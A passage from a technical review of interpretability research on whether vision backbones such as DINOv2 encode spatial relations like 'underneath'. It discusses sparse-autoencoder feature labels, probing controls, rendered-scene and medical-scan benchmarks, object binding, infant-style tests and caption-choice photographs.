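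Even if "underneath" had been included, a good click score would not have shown which reading was correct, because someone who thinks the feature marks bellies and someone who thinks it marks things near the ground might click on almost the same spot in a photograph of a zebra. The descriptions have a related problem because the crops are 96 pixels wide and cover only about 18 per cent of the area of a 224-pixel image. A crop centred on a cup may therefore cut off the table that makes "under" true.

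The heatmaps in this study come from RISE, the masking method used on the "Elsewhere" features, so they show what a feature depends on. If a feature depends on both a cup and a table above it, its heatmap should cover both objects, while a belly detector's should stay on the belly. Participants would therefore have a better chance of recognising a relation from RISE heatmaps than from activation maps. But they might also find such a feature harder to interpret. Across the six models, Colin and colleagues found that participants did better when the heatmaps were concentrated in small areas (a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click scores), and a relation between two objects would tend to spread the heatmap out.

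### Checking labels written by a model

Meissen and colleagues call their measures semantic label quality. A multimodal model first writes a label for a feature. In a separate call, a multimodal model then judges whether the label applies to each of up to 200 new images, half of which activate the feature. The score compares these judgements with the feature's actual activity, with chance at 50 per cent.

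Meissen and colleagues validated the approach on DINOv3 with 14 known attributes of computer-generated faces, such as glasses, beards and open mouths. None of the attributes is a spatial relation. The model's labels scored 85.2 per cent on average, close to the 88.2 per cent for the true labels, but some were wrong. For example, "red lipstick" was labelled as dark or black lipstick, and "dark hair" as natural hair with no head covering. They acknowledge that the score measures consistency, not correctness, so a wrong label can score highly if it tends to apply to the same images as the right one. A label such as "underneath" could therefore be wrong and still score highly in photographs where undersides, shadows and the ground occur together.

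The opposite error is also possible, because the judge assesses whole images. Almost every photograph shows something under something else, such as the ground under a zebra. A judge who took "underneath" literally would say yes to nearly all 200 images and do no better than chance, even if the feature tracked the relation perfectly. In a fair test, the judge would have to see a marked patch and decide whether the object there is under another object.

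The images shown to the model for contrast also affect the label it writes. Adding random images on which the feature was inactive raised the score for faces from 62.0 to 65.9 per cent. Meissen and colleagues then tried to find real images that resembled the active ones in everything except the concept. Using these images lowered the scores on all three sets of images, and they infer that real images with only one such difference are rare. Photographs that differ only in whether the cup is on the table or under it are probably rare too.

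### What a score for "underneath" would need

The search that Stevens and colleagues ran on DINOv3 could score features for "underneath", given photographs with labels for the patches of objects that are under others. The labels would also have to record what the other objects are, to make sure that the pairs vary. (The same labels could serve to train a probe.)

The labelled set would need near misses, such as objects above or beside the reference object, as well as undersides of things with nothing over them. Suppose someone labels 100 patches from objects that are under something and 100 from objects that aren't. In ordinary photographs, perhaps 80 of the "under" patches and 40 of the others lie in the lower half of the frame. A feature that fires on anything in the lower half then has a precision of 80/120, or 0.67, and a recall of 0.80, which gives an F1 score of 0.73. If half the patches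 of each kind lie in the lower half, the same feature's F1 score is only 0.50.

Finally, the score has to allow for the number of features searched. Suppose there are 20 test images, ten with "under" and ten with "above", and a dictionary of 16,000 features that fire at random on half of all images. The chance that one feature gets at least $k$ images right is

$$\frac{1}{2^{20}}\sum_{j=k}^{20}\binom{20}{j}$$

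and multiplying by 16,000 gives the number of features that should do so by luck:

| Images right, out of 20 | Chance for one feature | Expected number among 16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 17 | 0.0013 | 21 |
| At least 18 | 0.0002 | 3.2 |
| At least 19 | 0.00002 | 0.3 |
| All 20 | 0.000001 | 0.015 |

If 16,000 meaningless features were tested on 20 images, about three should get at least 18 right by chance, so a score of 18 is weak evidence that a feature represents "underneath". The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false match below 5 per cent by dividing 0.05 by the number of features. A feature then counts as a match only if a meaningless feature would have at most a 0.000003 chance of scoring as well. With 20 images, only a perfect score meets this standard. With 1,000 images, about 57 per cent correct would be enough, but a feature that is wrong 43 per cent of the time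 is too inaccurate to be called "underneath".

Klotz and colleagues found the same effect in practice: the best matches of an SAE with random weights improved as its dictionary grew. They corrected for this by subtracting the untrained SAE's score from the trained one's. For a single claim about "underneath", one could choose the best feature on half of the images and score it on the other half. A feature that matched only by luck should then fall back to chance. One could also shuffle the labels many times, repeat the whole search each time, and count how often the best score reaches the one obtained with the real labels. Unlike the calculation above, this doesn't assume that features fire independently or on half of all images.

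Browsing a dictionary for interesting clusters is also a search, even though nobody counts the comparisons. But correcting for the search rules out only luck. If every "under" patch in the labelled set were low in the frame, a feature that responds only to low position would pass on both halves of the images and beat every shuffle.

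## Evidence from probes on frozen backbones

A dictionary search can miss "underneath" if DINOv2 spreads the relation over many features. A probe avoids this problem because it uses all 768 numbers of a token. Researchers have used probes to test vision models for directions between objects, the arrangement of organs in medical scans and whether two patches belong to the same object. These studies come closer to testing relations than the dictionary studies do, but a probe can predict a label from information that has little to do with the relation.

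### What a successful probe shows

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled images through a backbone whose weights stay fixed and fits a small classifier to the activations. The simplest kind is linear:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $x$ is a token and $p$ is the predicted probability that its patch has the property. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on images left out of training.

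High accuracy means that the activations contain information that predicts the label, in a form the probe can use. It doesn't show what that information is or whether the backbone uses it. Low accuracy doesn't show that the information is missing, because a different probe might do better on the same activations.

A powerful probe may also learn the task itself, by memorising which activations go with which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this in language models. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Such labels have nothing to do with grammar, so any success at predicting them must come from the probe. They called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

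$$\text{Selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{task}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

When they probed for parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

Later work found problems with this measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task only memorises, so the task doesn't resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5 per cent on a control task, 19.8 points below its score on the real task. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

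A control with random labels doesn't rule out that a probe for "underneath" relies on image position. The same is true of shuffled labels in a search for a single feature. Suppose half of the labelled patches lie in the lower half of the frame, and 80 per cent of these are "under" something, compared with 20 per cent of the patches in the upper half. A probe that uses only height is right 80 per cent of the time. Shuffling the labels across all patches lowers its accuracy to 50 per cent, so its selectivity of 30 points comes entirely from height.

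A study of language models, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), suggests a better control, which shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position in the text. In the example, this would mean shuffling the labels separately within each half of the frame. The lower half would still contain 80 per cent "under" patches, so the probe would still score 80 per cent and its selectivity would correctly be zero.

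### Directions between objects in rendered scenes

The largest test of relations in frozen backbones uses computer-generated images. *SpaRRTa* (Kargin, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) places objects in five detailed environments built with the game software Unreal Engine 5: a forest, a desert, a winter town, a valley with a bridge, and a city. Each task uses three objects, such as a camel, a cactus and a human. The probe classifies the direction from a source object to a target object as left, right, front or back, so guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy. Directions are relative to the camera in the easier version and to the human in the scene in the harder one.

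They discarded arrangements within 15 degrees of the diagonals, where "left" is hard to distinguish from "front". They used 5,000 images per environment for the camera's viewpoint and 10,000 for the human's. For each triple, they trained a separate probe on 80 per cent of the images, used 10 per cent to choose its settings and tested it on the rest. They repeated this for three triples per environment and two random seeds.

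The probes differ in how they combine the patch tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ into the input of the final classifier:

- Average pooling gives every patch the same weight, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i$. The whole probe has 4,612 parameters.
- Learned weights replace this with $\sum_i \alpha_i x_i$, where a small scoring function computes each $\alpha_i$ from the patch's own token. This adds only 769 parameters.
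- Multi-query attention uses four learned queries, each with its own set of weights, so one query can pick out the camel and another the cactus. This probe has 77,380 parameters.

Averaging the published scores over the five environments gives the following accuracies, in per cent. The models are mid-sized unless marked "Large".

| Backbone | Learned from | Average pooling | Learned weights | Multi-query | Multi-query, human's viewpoint |
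|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT (Large) | 3D data, starting from DINOv2 | 56.0 | 87.9 | 96.2 | 76.7 |
| DINOv2 with registers (Large) | Images alone | 69.7 | 86.5 | 95.2 | 74.9 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 63.6 | 84.8 | 94.4 | 70.7 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 60.5 | 88.1 | 93.2 | 69.7 |
| DINOv2 with registers | Images alone | 64.0 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 67.1 |
| MAE | Filling in masked pixels | 59.9 | 84.9 | 92.6 | 70.7 |
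| CroCo v2 | Filling in one view from another | 52.1 | 80.9 | 89.6 | 67.5 |
| CroCo | Filling in one view from another | 49.0 | 79.2 | 89.5 | 67.4 |
| MaskFeat | Predicting edge patterns in masked patches | 47.3 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 67.3 |
| DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2 | Images alone | 59.6 | 87.1 | 88.6 | 63.7 |
| SPA | Several views of each scene | 50.9 | 73.3 | 85.8 | 64.9 |
| DeiT | Class labels | 52.4 | 59.2 | 77.5 | 56.9 |
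| CLIP | Captions | 41.3 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 53.4 |

DINOv2's patch tokens therefore contain enough information to tell where one object is relative to another. DINOv2 learned this without captions, and CLIP, which was trained on them, comes last in every column except the one for learned weights, where it is only just ahead of DeiT.

We would expect the gap between average pooling and the other probes if object and position are separate parts of a token. Suppose the camel's token is camel + left and the cactus's token is cactus + right. Their average stays the same if the camel and cactus trade places, because it contains camel, cactus, left and right either way. A probe that first selects the camel's patches can still detect "left" in them. Average pooling does score well above chance, though, so either DINOv2's tokens aren't quite this simple or the scenes contain other clues.

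### A clue from the camera

The probe with learned weights also ends up with a single vector, yet it does much better than average pooling. One reason could be that it doesn't have to compare two objects. Kargin and colleagues point the camera at the centre of the group formed by the source, the target and the human, so a target on the left of the picture is probably also to the left of the source.

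The usefulness of this clue can be roughly estimated. If the sideways positions of the three objects are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the target's offset from the centre of the group has a correlation of 0.87 with its offset from the source. The two offsets then have the same sign 83 per cent of the time, so a probe that found only the camel could tell left from right that often. Discarding ambiguous arrangements should raise this figure. The estimate ignores perspective and doesn't cover front and back, but on level ground objects farther from the camera also appear higher in the picture.

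*Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) documents the same shortcut in photographs where one object stays at the centre and another moves around it. A probe on a pooled vector could choose the right caption from the moving object's position alone. When the two objects swapped places, the pooled vector no longer distinguished the two arrangements.

### What SpaRRTa leaves untested

The training and test images in the main benchmark show the same objects in the same environments and differ only in the placement of the objects and the camera. A good score therefore shows that a probe can learn "camel left of cactus" from thousands of examples in one desert, but a different probe might need to learn "fox left of tent" from scratch. The score doesn't show that the backbone has a feature that responds to a relation regardless of the objects.

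Kargin and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on transfer. They trained a probe on desert scenes with a camel, a cactus and a human, then replaced the cactus with a barrel and used a different human. After fine-tuning on 25 images of the new triple, the probe for the large DINOv2 reached 82.0 per cent from the camera's viewpoint, compared with 82.4 per cent for a new probe trained on 500 such images. Some of what the probe learned about direction evidently carried over to the barrel, though the camel and the desert stayed the same.

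The researchers also took 1,000 photographs of three Lego objects and tested whether probes could identify directions from the viewpoint of a Lego figure. With the large DINOv2, a probe trained first on rendered scenes and then on the photographs reached 56.9 per cent, against 47.7 per cent for a probe that started from random weights. With the original DINO, training on rendered scenes first gave no benefit (61.9 against 63.3 per cent).

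The benchmark has no label for "above" or "below". All of its objects stand on the ground, and Kargin and colleagues list support and containment among the things it doesn't evaluate. DINOv2's results make it plausible that a similar probe would succeed for "under", but that probe could exploit stronger clues from image position.

### Organs in medical scans

The position and arrangement of organs in the body are unusually regular. In *Do Medical Vision Models Reason About Anatomy?*, Akash and colleagues (2026) used abdominal CT scans in which experts had outlined 16 organs. They cut each organ out of a slice, enlarged it to fill a separate image and gave these tiles to frozen backbones. In one task, the probe had to predict each organ's coordinates in the original slice. In the other, it received the tiles in random order and had to put them back in place on a grid. A slice counted as correct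 only if the probe placed every organ correctly.

The study compared two kinds of head (the trained part on top of the backbone). The simple head takes one pooled vector, while the transformer head takes all the tokens and can compare them through attention.

| Frozen backbone | Location error, simple head | Location error, transformer head | Slices arranged correctly, simple head | Slices arranged correctly, transformer head |
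|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadDINO | 9.88 pixels | 9.63 pixels | 22.1% | 64.2% |
| BiomedCLIP | 10.47 pixels | 9.89 pixels | 0.7% | 67.8% |
| SAM-Med2D | 10.12 pixels | 10.21 pixels | 6.5% | 63.4% |

RadDINO, which learned from X-ray images without labels, is the closest of the three to DINOv2. With either head it locates organs to within about 10 pixels, but with the simple head it arranges them correctly in fewer than a quarter of the slices. This all-or-nothing score somewhat exaggerates the failure, since with the same head it put the liver in the right place 93 per cent of the time and each kidney more than 70 per cent of the time. It placed the oesophagus correctly only 13 per cent of the time.

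When Akash and colleagues applied the trained probes to a second collection of scans without retraining, RadDINO's location error rose to almost 70 pixels. In another task, the probe had to judge from a whole slice whether one organ was to the left or right of another. RadDINO with the transformer head was right every time on the first collection but only 50.8 per cent of the time on the second, no better than guessing. The researchers had included mirror-image slices to stop the probe from memorising a fixed order, but it still relied on regularities specific to the first collection.

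The only task without a usual answer was to judge whether the two kidneys were the same size or one was larger. No combination of backbone and head clearly beat the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Akash and colleagues caution that the labels may be noisy, because a flat slice can cut the two kidneys at different levels. The pattern still suggests that a probe for "underneath" could appear to compare two objects after learning only where each one usually is.

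### Stored in the tokens or computed by the head

RadDINO's score may jump from 22.1 to 64.2 per cent because the tokens already encode how the organs are arranged and pooling prevents the simple head from using this information. Alternatively, the tokens may encode only where each organ belongs, and the transformer head computes the arrangement. Akash and colleagues suggest both, writing that relational structure "has to be computed outside the encoder" and then that a pooled probe makes it appear absent "when it is still there in the tokens".

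In the tile task, the way the images were prepared suggests that the head computes the spatial relations. If the frozen backbone processes each tile separately, as the set-up implies, it never receives two organs together, so none of its tokens can encode a relation between them. The transformer head can still solve the task by estimating each organ's usual position from its appearance and sorting the tiles by that position.

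In an ordinary photograph the backbone sees both objects, so either explanation could be right. Computing the relation from positions takes very little, though. Suppose every token encodes its height $r$ in the frame, with 0 at the top, along some direction $u$, so that $u \cdot x = r_x$. Given one token from a cup and one from a table, a linear probe can calculate

$$p = \sigma\big(k\,(u \cdot x - u \cdot y)\big)$$

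For a cup at height 0.7 and a tabletop at 0.4, the difference is 0.3, so with a large enough $k$ the probe assigns a high probability to the cup being lower. The same comparison would work for any pair of objects, even though neither token contains information about the other object.

Kargin and colleagues' visualisations of the four queries suggest that their best probe does something similar. On VGGT, the queries tend to divide their attention between the source and the target, as a probe would need to do to compare two stored positions. Probes on everyday photographs could also be comparing positions. Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SAVERA*, report a balanced accuracy of 76.1 per cent for spatial relations from the large DINOv2's features, but they derived the labels from boxes drawn around the objects, so the positions of the boxes determine the answer. *RelateAnything* (2026) reports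 that, on another benchmark, a baseline given only the boxes and not the image scored 68.8 on spatial relations.

This matters for the "underneath" cluster because an SAE computes each coefficient from a single token, so a head that combines a cup's token with a table's can succeed even if no SAE feature for "under" exists. A closer parallel to an SAE would be a probe that receives only one token from the cup and predicts whether the cup is under something. To succeed on cups at the same height in the frame, with similar surroundings, it would need information that attention had carried over from the table. None of these studies ran that test.

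Kargin and colleagues measured where each object's patches attend in the large DINOv2 and in VGGT, which began as a copy of it. In the later layers, VGGT's patches on the human attend less to the human and more to the tree and the truck than DINOv2's do. VGGT also does better than DINOv2 with both kinds of selective pooling, but worse with average pooling. Kargin and colleagues infer that training on 3D data made the patch tokens encode more about other objects. If they are right, DINOv2's own training leaves room for improvement in this respect, though attention weights alone don't show what information moves between patches.

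### Which patches belong to one object

A network can't tell a cup under a table from the lower half of a vase unless it encodes whether two patches belong to the same object. Researchers call this binding. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether pairs of patches in the ADE20K photographs belong to the same object.

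A linear probe that treats the two tokens alike computes $\sigma(w \cdot x + w \cdot y + b)$, which can't work in general. In a scene with two objects, suppose a patch of the first contributes 3 to the score and a patch of the second contributes 1. Pairs within the objects score 6 and 2, and a mixed pair scores 4. Since the mixed pair always falls midway between the other two, no threshold can separate it from both. Li and colleagues therefore also used a quadratic probe, which multiplies the tokens together:

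$$p = \sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b)$$

On the large DINOv2, this probe classified 90.2 per cent of patch pairs correctly, compared with 72.6 per cent for always answering "different". It also did better than a probe that first assigned each patch to an object class and then compared the classes, so the tokens encode more than object class. The probe's accuracy was 87.5 per cent on the mid-sized DINOv2, 84.2 per cent on a model trained on class labels, 82.9 per cent on CLIP and only 76.3 per cent on MAE.

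MAE performed almost as well as DINOv2 on SpaRRTa, so a backbone can apparently support accurate judgements of direction without a strong signal for which patches belong together. This is easier to explain if the probe finds two familiar objects and compares their positions than if it reads a relation already built from whole objects.

Being part of the same object is also a simpler relation than "under" because the order of the patches doesn't matter. Li and colleagues built this into their probe by making $W_1^\top W_2$ symmetric, so swapping $x$ and $y$ doesn't change the output. A probe for "under" would need an asymmetric matrix or a difference between the tokens, as in the height example.

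The 90 per cent figure also doesn't show how much the result depends on distance. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) reports that the chance of a probe linking two patches of one object falls steadily as they get farther apart, until it levels off above zero. The part of the signal that doesn't fade with distance tends to track the kind of object. Binding is therefore weaker on large objects, and two separate objects of the same kind are easier to confuse. If a zebra fills the frame, a network might fail to link the belly to the back and treat the back as a separate object above it. A feature that relied on this signal would then fire on the lower part of the zebra, as the "underneath" features do, even if it had developed to detect one object under another.

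### Which properties belong to one object

Binding also covers properties, such as whether it is the circle or the square that is blue. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much of this information DINOv2 keeps. They define it as the reduction in uncertainty about which objects a scene contains, once the activations $Z$ are known:

$$I(O; Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

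$O$ lists which of the possible objects are present, and $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. A probe's average loss on new images can't be lower than $H(O \mid Z)$, apart from sampling error, so subtracting that loss from $H(O)$ gives a lower bound on the information $Z$ contains about $O$.

The main experiment used generated pictures with 18 objects each, drawn from the 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. The uncertainty about a picture's objects was 39.9 bits. A deep neural network that took DINOv2-Large's class token as input recovered 48.5 per cent of this information, leaving 20.6 bits unexplained. A probe that used attention to select among the patch tokens recovered 92.2 per cent, leaving 3.1 bits.

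The type of probe also mattered. A linear probe on the class token recovered 14.3 per cent of the information, and almost all of that came from knowing which colours and shapes were present. Once Huang and colleagues accounted for this, less than 1 per cent remained. The class token does contain information about which colour goes with which shape, but mostly in products of its entries, which a linear probe can't use.

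DINOv2's high score for patch tokens may not carry over to relations between objects. The coloured shapes never overlapped, so a patch on a blue circle shows both its colour and part of its outline, and the token can bind the two just by encoding its own part of the image. With "under", the second object is usually in a different patch. Objects under tables are also often partly hidden. In rendered scenes of simple solids, the share of binding information that Huang and colleagues recovered from DINOv2 fell from 58.7 to 45.0 per cent as they lowered the camera and more objects blocked each other. That test combined the class token with an average of the patch tokens, so some of the missing information may still have been in individual patch tokens.

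Huang and colleagues note that their probes measure what can be decoded, not what the model uses. Li and colleagues report that removing the same-object signal from the activations worsens performance on other tasks and on the training objective. This makes it more likely that DINOv2 uses information about which patches belong to the same object, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the vertical order of objects.

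### Where spatial properties appear in the network

If a network has to recognise edges and objects before it can relate them, probes should be able to decode edges and objects from earlier layers than the relations between them. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, fitted two probes to each layer of a 12-layer vision transformer trained to classify images. One predicted whether a patch contained an object boundary, and the other predicted the patch's distance from the camera.

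| Layer | Boundaries (average precision, higher is better) | Depth (average error, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before any attention) | 0.456 | 1.13 m |
| 3 | 0.817 | 1.08 m |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.88 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.88 m |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.99 m |

Sanghavi reports that probe performance peaks at layers 5 and 6 for boundaries and at layer 8 for depth, and concludes that depth takes two or three more layers to develop. The depth errors at layers 5 and 8 are the same to four decimal places, so the size of this lag is uncertain. Layer 3 is better evidence that boundaries develop before depth, because the boundary score there is almost at its maximum but the depth error has hardly improved.

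As a control, Sanghavi repeated the probing on a network with random weights. The depth error was about 1.1 metres, still better than predicting the same depth for every patch. This is probably because the bottom of an indoor photograph usually shows things close to the camera, and even an untrained network passes on the position of each patch. A probe for "under" would also benefit from image position, so an untrained network would be a useful baseline there.

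The study also includes a causal check. If $\hat{w}$ is the direction that the depth probe reads, scaled to length one, then

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

removes that direction from a token $h$. This raised the probe's error by between 49 and 165 per cent, depending on the layer, while removing a random direction usually made little difference. But a linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$, and after the removal $w \cdot h'$ is zero for every patch. The probe then predicts the same depth everywhere, whatever the network does with the direction. Random directions are nearly perpendicular to $w$ in a space with 768 dimensions, so removing one was always likely to be harmless. Sanghavi acknowledges that the experiment shows what the probe needs and not what the model uses to classify images. Fitting a new probe after the removal would at least show whether depth could still be read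 from the other directions.

In another experiment, Sanghavi swapped the depth component between pairs of images at one layer and measured how far the outputs of probes at later layers shifted to match. A swap at layer 8 kept 76 per cent of its effect one layer later and 18 per cent at layer 12, while a swap at layer 1 kept only 12 per cent after one layer. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer. The effect could also fade because each layer's probe reads a slightly different direction, in which case the swapped component might still be present but no longer line up with the later probes.

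These results come from a model trained on class labels, and DINOv2 may develop these features at different depths. In its 24-layer version, Li and colleagues found the strongest same-object signal about three-quarters of the way through. Kargin and colleagues got their best results for directions at layers 18 and 20 in the large DINOv2 and VGGT. The two signals peak at similar depths, which would make sense if the network had to separate objects before relating them. A probe that locates two objects and compares their positions would also work best where the objects are easiest to tell apart.

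## Evidence from controlled images

Probes and features can track a spatial relation by responding to cues that often accompany it in ordinary photographs, such as an object's height in the frame. Controlled images separate the relation from these cues. The experimenter changes how two objects are arranged, keeps everything else the same, and measures how a network's activations or answers change.

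Psychologists have long used pictures of this kind to study how babies understand spatial relations such as "above", because babies can't answer questions about them. Davidson, Orhan and Lake (2024) adapted the method for vision models in *Spatial relation categorization in infants and deep neural networks*.

### Above, below and between in infants and networks

In the infant studies, a baby sees several pictures of a dot in different places above a horizontal bar. The baby then sees two new pictures, one with the dot in a new place above the bar and one with the dot below it. Babies tend to look longer at what seems new, so a longer look at the dot below the bar suggests that they had grouped the earlier pictures as "above". Infants can do this at 3 to 4 months, but they can't tell a dot between two bars from a dot outside them until 6 to 7 months. Both abilities appear about three months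 later if the test pictures show an unfamiliar object instead of the dot.

For the networks, Davidson and colleagues used three pictures per trial: a familiar one $f$, a test picture $s$ with the same relation, and a test picture $o$ with the other relation. The network turns each picture into a single vector, and a trial counts as correct if

$$\cos(f, s) > \cos(f, o)$$

The dot is equally far from its original place in both test pictures, so distance alone doesn't favour either picture, and guessing would score 50 per cent. There were 1,024 trials for each relation in each of three drawing styles. None of the networks was trained on relations. Some learned from ImageNet, and others from SAYCam, which includes 221 hours of video from a camera on one baby's head. The table gives some of the results, in per cent. DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2, and ResNeXt is a convolutional network.

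| | Above/below, same object | Above/below, new object | Between, same object | Between, new object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at which infants succeed | 3–4 months | 6–7 months | 6–7 months | 9–10 months |
| ResNeXt, untrained | 58 | 56 | 51 | 51 |
| ResNeXt, ImageNet with labels | 89 | 78 | 66 | 58 |
| ResNeXt, DINO on ImageNet | 93 | 82 | 64 | 57 |
| Vision transformer, DINO on ImageNet | 92 | 77 | 76 | 59 |
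| Vision transformer, DINO on SAYCam | 97 | 89 | 91 | 73 |

The trained networks do best on the task that infants master first and worst on the one infants master last. The same order held when Davidson and colleagues replaced the dots and bars with rendered scenes of objects such as rubber ducks and toy robots.

The networks no longer matched infants when Davidson and colleagues rotated the pictures by 90 degrees to test left/right. Infants of 3 to 4 months can tell left from right, but nearly all the networks scored at chance or below. Davidson and colleagues suspected this was because standard training includes mirror images of the training pictures, which teaches a network to treat left and right alike. To check, they retrained ResNeXt on SAYCam in three ways. With horizontal mirroring, it did well on above/below and badly on left/right. With vertical mirroring, the pattern reversed.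 Without any mirroring, it did well on both, and only slightly worse on left/right.

This result also offers a way to pass the above/below test without representing the relation. To get to the other side of a horizontal bar, the dot has to move up or down, but it can reach a new place on the same side by moving sideways. Suppose the distance between two embeddings depends only on how far the dot has moved:

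$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{(w_x \Delta x)^2 + (w_y \Delta y)^2}$$

Mirroring makes the network less sensitive to sideways movement, which lowers $w_x$. Whenever $w_x$ is smaller than $w_y$, the network rates the same-side picture as more similar and passes, even though the formula doesn't include the bar. It would then fail on left/right for the same reason. This can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained without mirroring passed both tests, which would require $w_x$ to be both smaller and larger than $w_y$. But it could account for much of the 92 per cent. Erasing the bar and repeating the trials would show how much, since a network that depends only on the dot's height would do just as well without it.

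Davidson and colleagues also moved an object across the whole canvas and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. The embeddings from trained networks separated into an "above" group and a "below" group. But because the bar never moved, the images with the object above the bar were the same ones that had it in the upper part of the picture.

Networks did worse than infants on containment. The familiar picture showed an object inside a container from a low angle. Two test pictures used a higher angle. One showed the object inside the container, and the other showed it behind the container, with about as much of it hidden as in the familiar picture. Six-month-old infants treat the two views of containment as alike, but most of the networks treated the "behind" picture as more similar to the familiar one. On average, trained networks were right 38.9 per cent of the time, but this rose to 79.8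 per cent when Davidson and colleagues compared activations from before the final pooling step. A linear classifier could also identify the relation from the pooled vectors with high accuracy, so the information was present, but it affected similarity less than how much of the object was visible. This is a reason for caution when grouping features by similarity, as Fel and colleagues seem to have done for the "underneath" cluster.

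Infants' success on such tasks is weak evidence about which relations matter to adults. *A benchmark dataset for perceiving object spatial relationships* (Woo, Kanwisher and Pramod, 2026), presented at a vision science meeting, provides images for comparing people and models on support, containment and attachment. These are physical relations, and "under a table" often involves one of them as well as a direction.

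### Photographs that differ only in "on" or "under"

*What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) introduced the best-known set of controlled photographs that covers "under". The collection, What'sUp, contains 820 photographs taken with a tripod. About half show a household object on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table or chair. The collection includes a dog on a table, so that a model couldn't succeed by assuming that dogs are under tables. For each photograph, a model had to choose among four captions that differ only in the preposition.

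All 18 models did poorly at the time. Over the whole collection, the best model scored 47.8 per cent, and two versions of CLIP scored 31.0 and 26.1 per cent. Guessing gives 25 per cent, and people score 100. Kamath and colleagues found that prepositions such as "under" occur in about 0.2 per cent of the captions in LAION-2B, a dataset widely used to train such models.

They also tested whether CLIP's image vectors contain a general direction for each relation. If they do, then

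$$I(\text{mug on table}) - I(\text{mug under table}) + I(\text{bowl under table})$$

should be closer to the vector for a bowl on a table than to those for a bowl under, left of or right of it. Across 7,200 such analogies, covering all four relations, this worked 9 per cent of the time on average. With four colours in place of the four relations, it worked 61 per cent of the time.

This is weaker evidence against a shared direction than it seems. Suppose the change from "under" to "on" has length $\ell$ for both the mug and the bowl, and let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the two change vectors. The squared distance from the predicted point to "bowl on table" is $2\ell^2(1-\rho)$, and to "bowl under table" it is $\ell^2$. The correct answer is closer only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. If the changes for different objects had a cosine of 0.4, the analogy would fail every time, even though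 the changes clearly had something in common. The low score therefore rules out a dominant direction for each relation in CLIP's whole-image vectors, but not a weaker one.

### Is the problem in the image encoder or in the link to language?

When a model chooses the wrong caption, its image encoder may have lost the arrangement, or the comparison with the text may have failed to use it. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested this by comparing CLIP with three models that feed the patch tokens of the same frozen CLIP encoder into a language model. They grouped the photographs into pairs, such as a mug on a table and the same mug under it, and gave the models two captions to choose from for each photograph. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which a model was right about both photographs, one or neither. The figures for one and neither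 are calculated from the accuracies they published.

| Model | On/under: both | One | Neither | Left/right: both | One | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 23 | 77 | 0 | 2 | 94 | 4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 52 | 48 | 0 | 93 | 7 | 0 |
| Phi-3-V | 58 | 41 | 1 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| LLaMA-3-V | 64 | 34 | 2 | 96 | 4 | 0 |

The share of fully correct pairs more than doubles for on/under and rises from almost zero to over 90 per cent for left/right, even though the image encoder is unchanged. Most of CLIP's failure therefore comes from how it compares images with text.

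The "one" and "neither" columns separate two kinds of error that the usual accuracy combines. A model that is right about only one photograph in a pair has chosen the same caption for both, while a model that is right about neither has swapped the captions. CLIP chose the same caption for both photographs in 77 per cent of the on/under pairs, but it never swapped them. If its score had ignored the arrangement, swapped pairs should have been about as common as correct ones. The score therefore responds to the difference between "on" and "under", but usually too weakly to overcome a preference for one of the captions. There is no sign of such a response for left/right.

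Much of the useful information was in CLIP's patch tokens. Li, Koh and Du trained one version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only CLIP's class token and another, in the same way, that received the patch tokens. The first got 8.7 per cent of on/under pairs fully correct, and the second got 52.4 per cent. Fine-tuning CLIP on LLaVA's training data, with CLIP's image encoder frozen, didn't help with left/right, even when the training included captions with deliberately wrong prepositions.

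Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Readout Blindness*, obtained a similar result without a language model or any training. Their method compares each patch with the words for the two objects, which gives a weight $\pi_{ij}$ for patch $i$ and word $j$. It then finds the weighted average position of each object,

$$c_j = \frac{\sum_i \pi_{ij}\, p_i}{\sum_i \pi_{ij}}$$

where $p_i$ is the place of patch $i$ in the frame, and chooses the caption that best fits the displacement between the two. On the What'sUp photographs with "on" and "under", the better of two versions raised the accuracy of SigLIP2 from 29.2 to 80.4 per cent, with guessing at 25. When Li, Du and colleagues paired the captions with unrelated images, it fell to 24.5 per cent, so the method doesn't owe its success to the captions alone. CLIP improved only from 27.0 to 41.2 per cent, which they link to more frequent errors in locating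 the objects.

They conclude that the frozen features retain direction. But the method takes the heights of the patches from the grid, not from the tokens. The tokens only have to show which patches belong to the mug and which to the table. A model could therefore pass the test with no feature for "under", and even with no information about position in its tokens.

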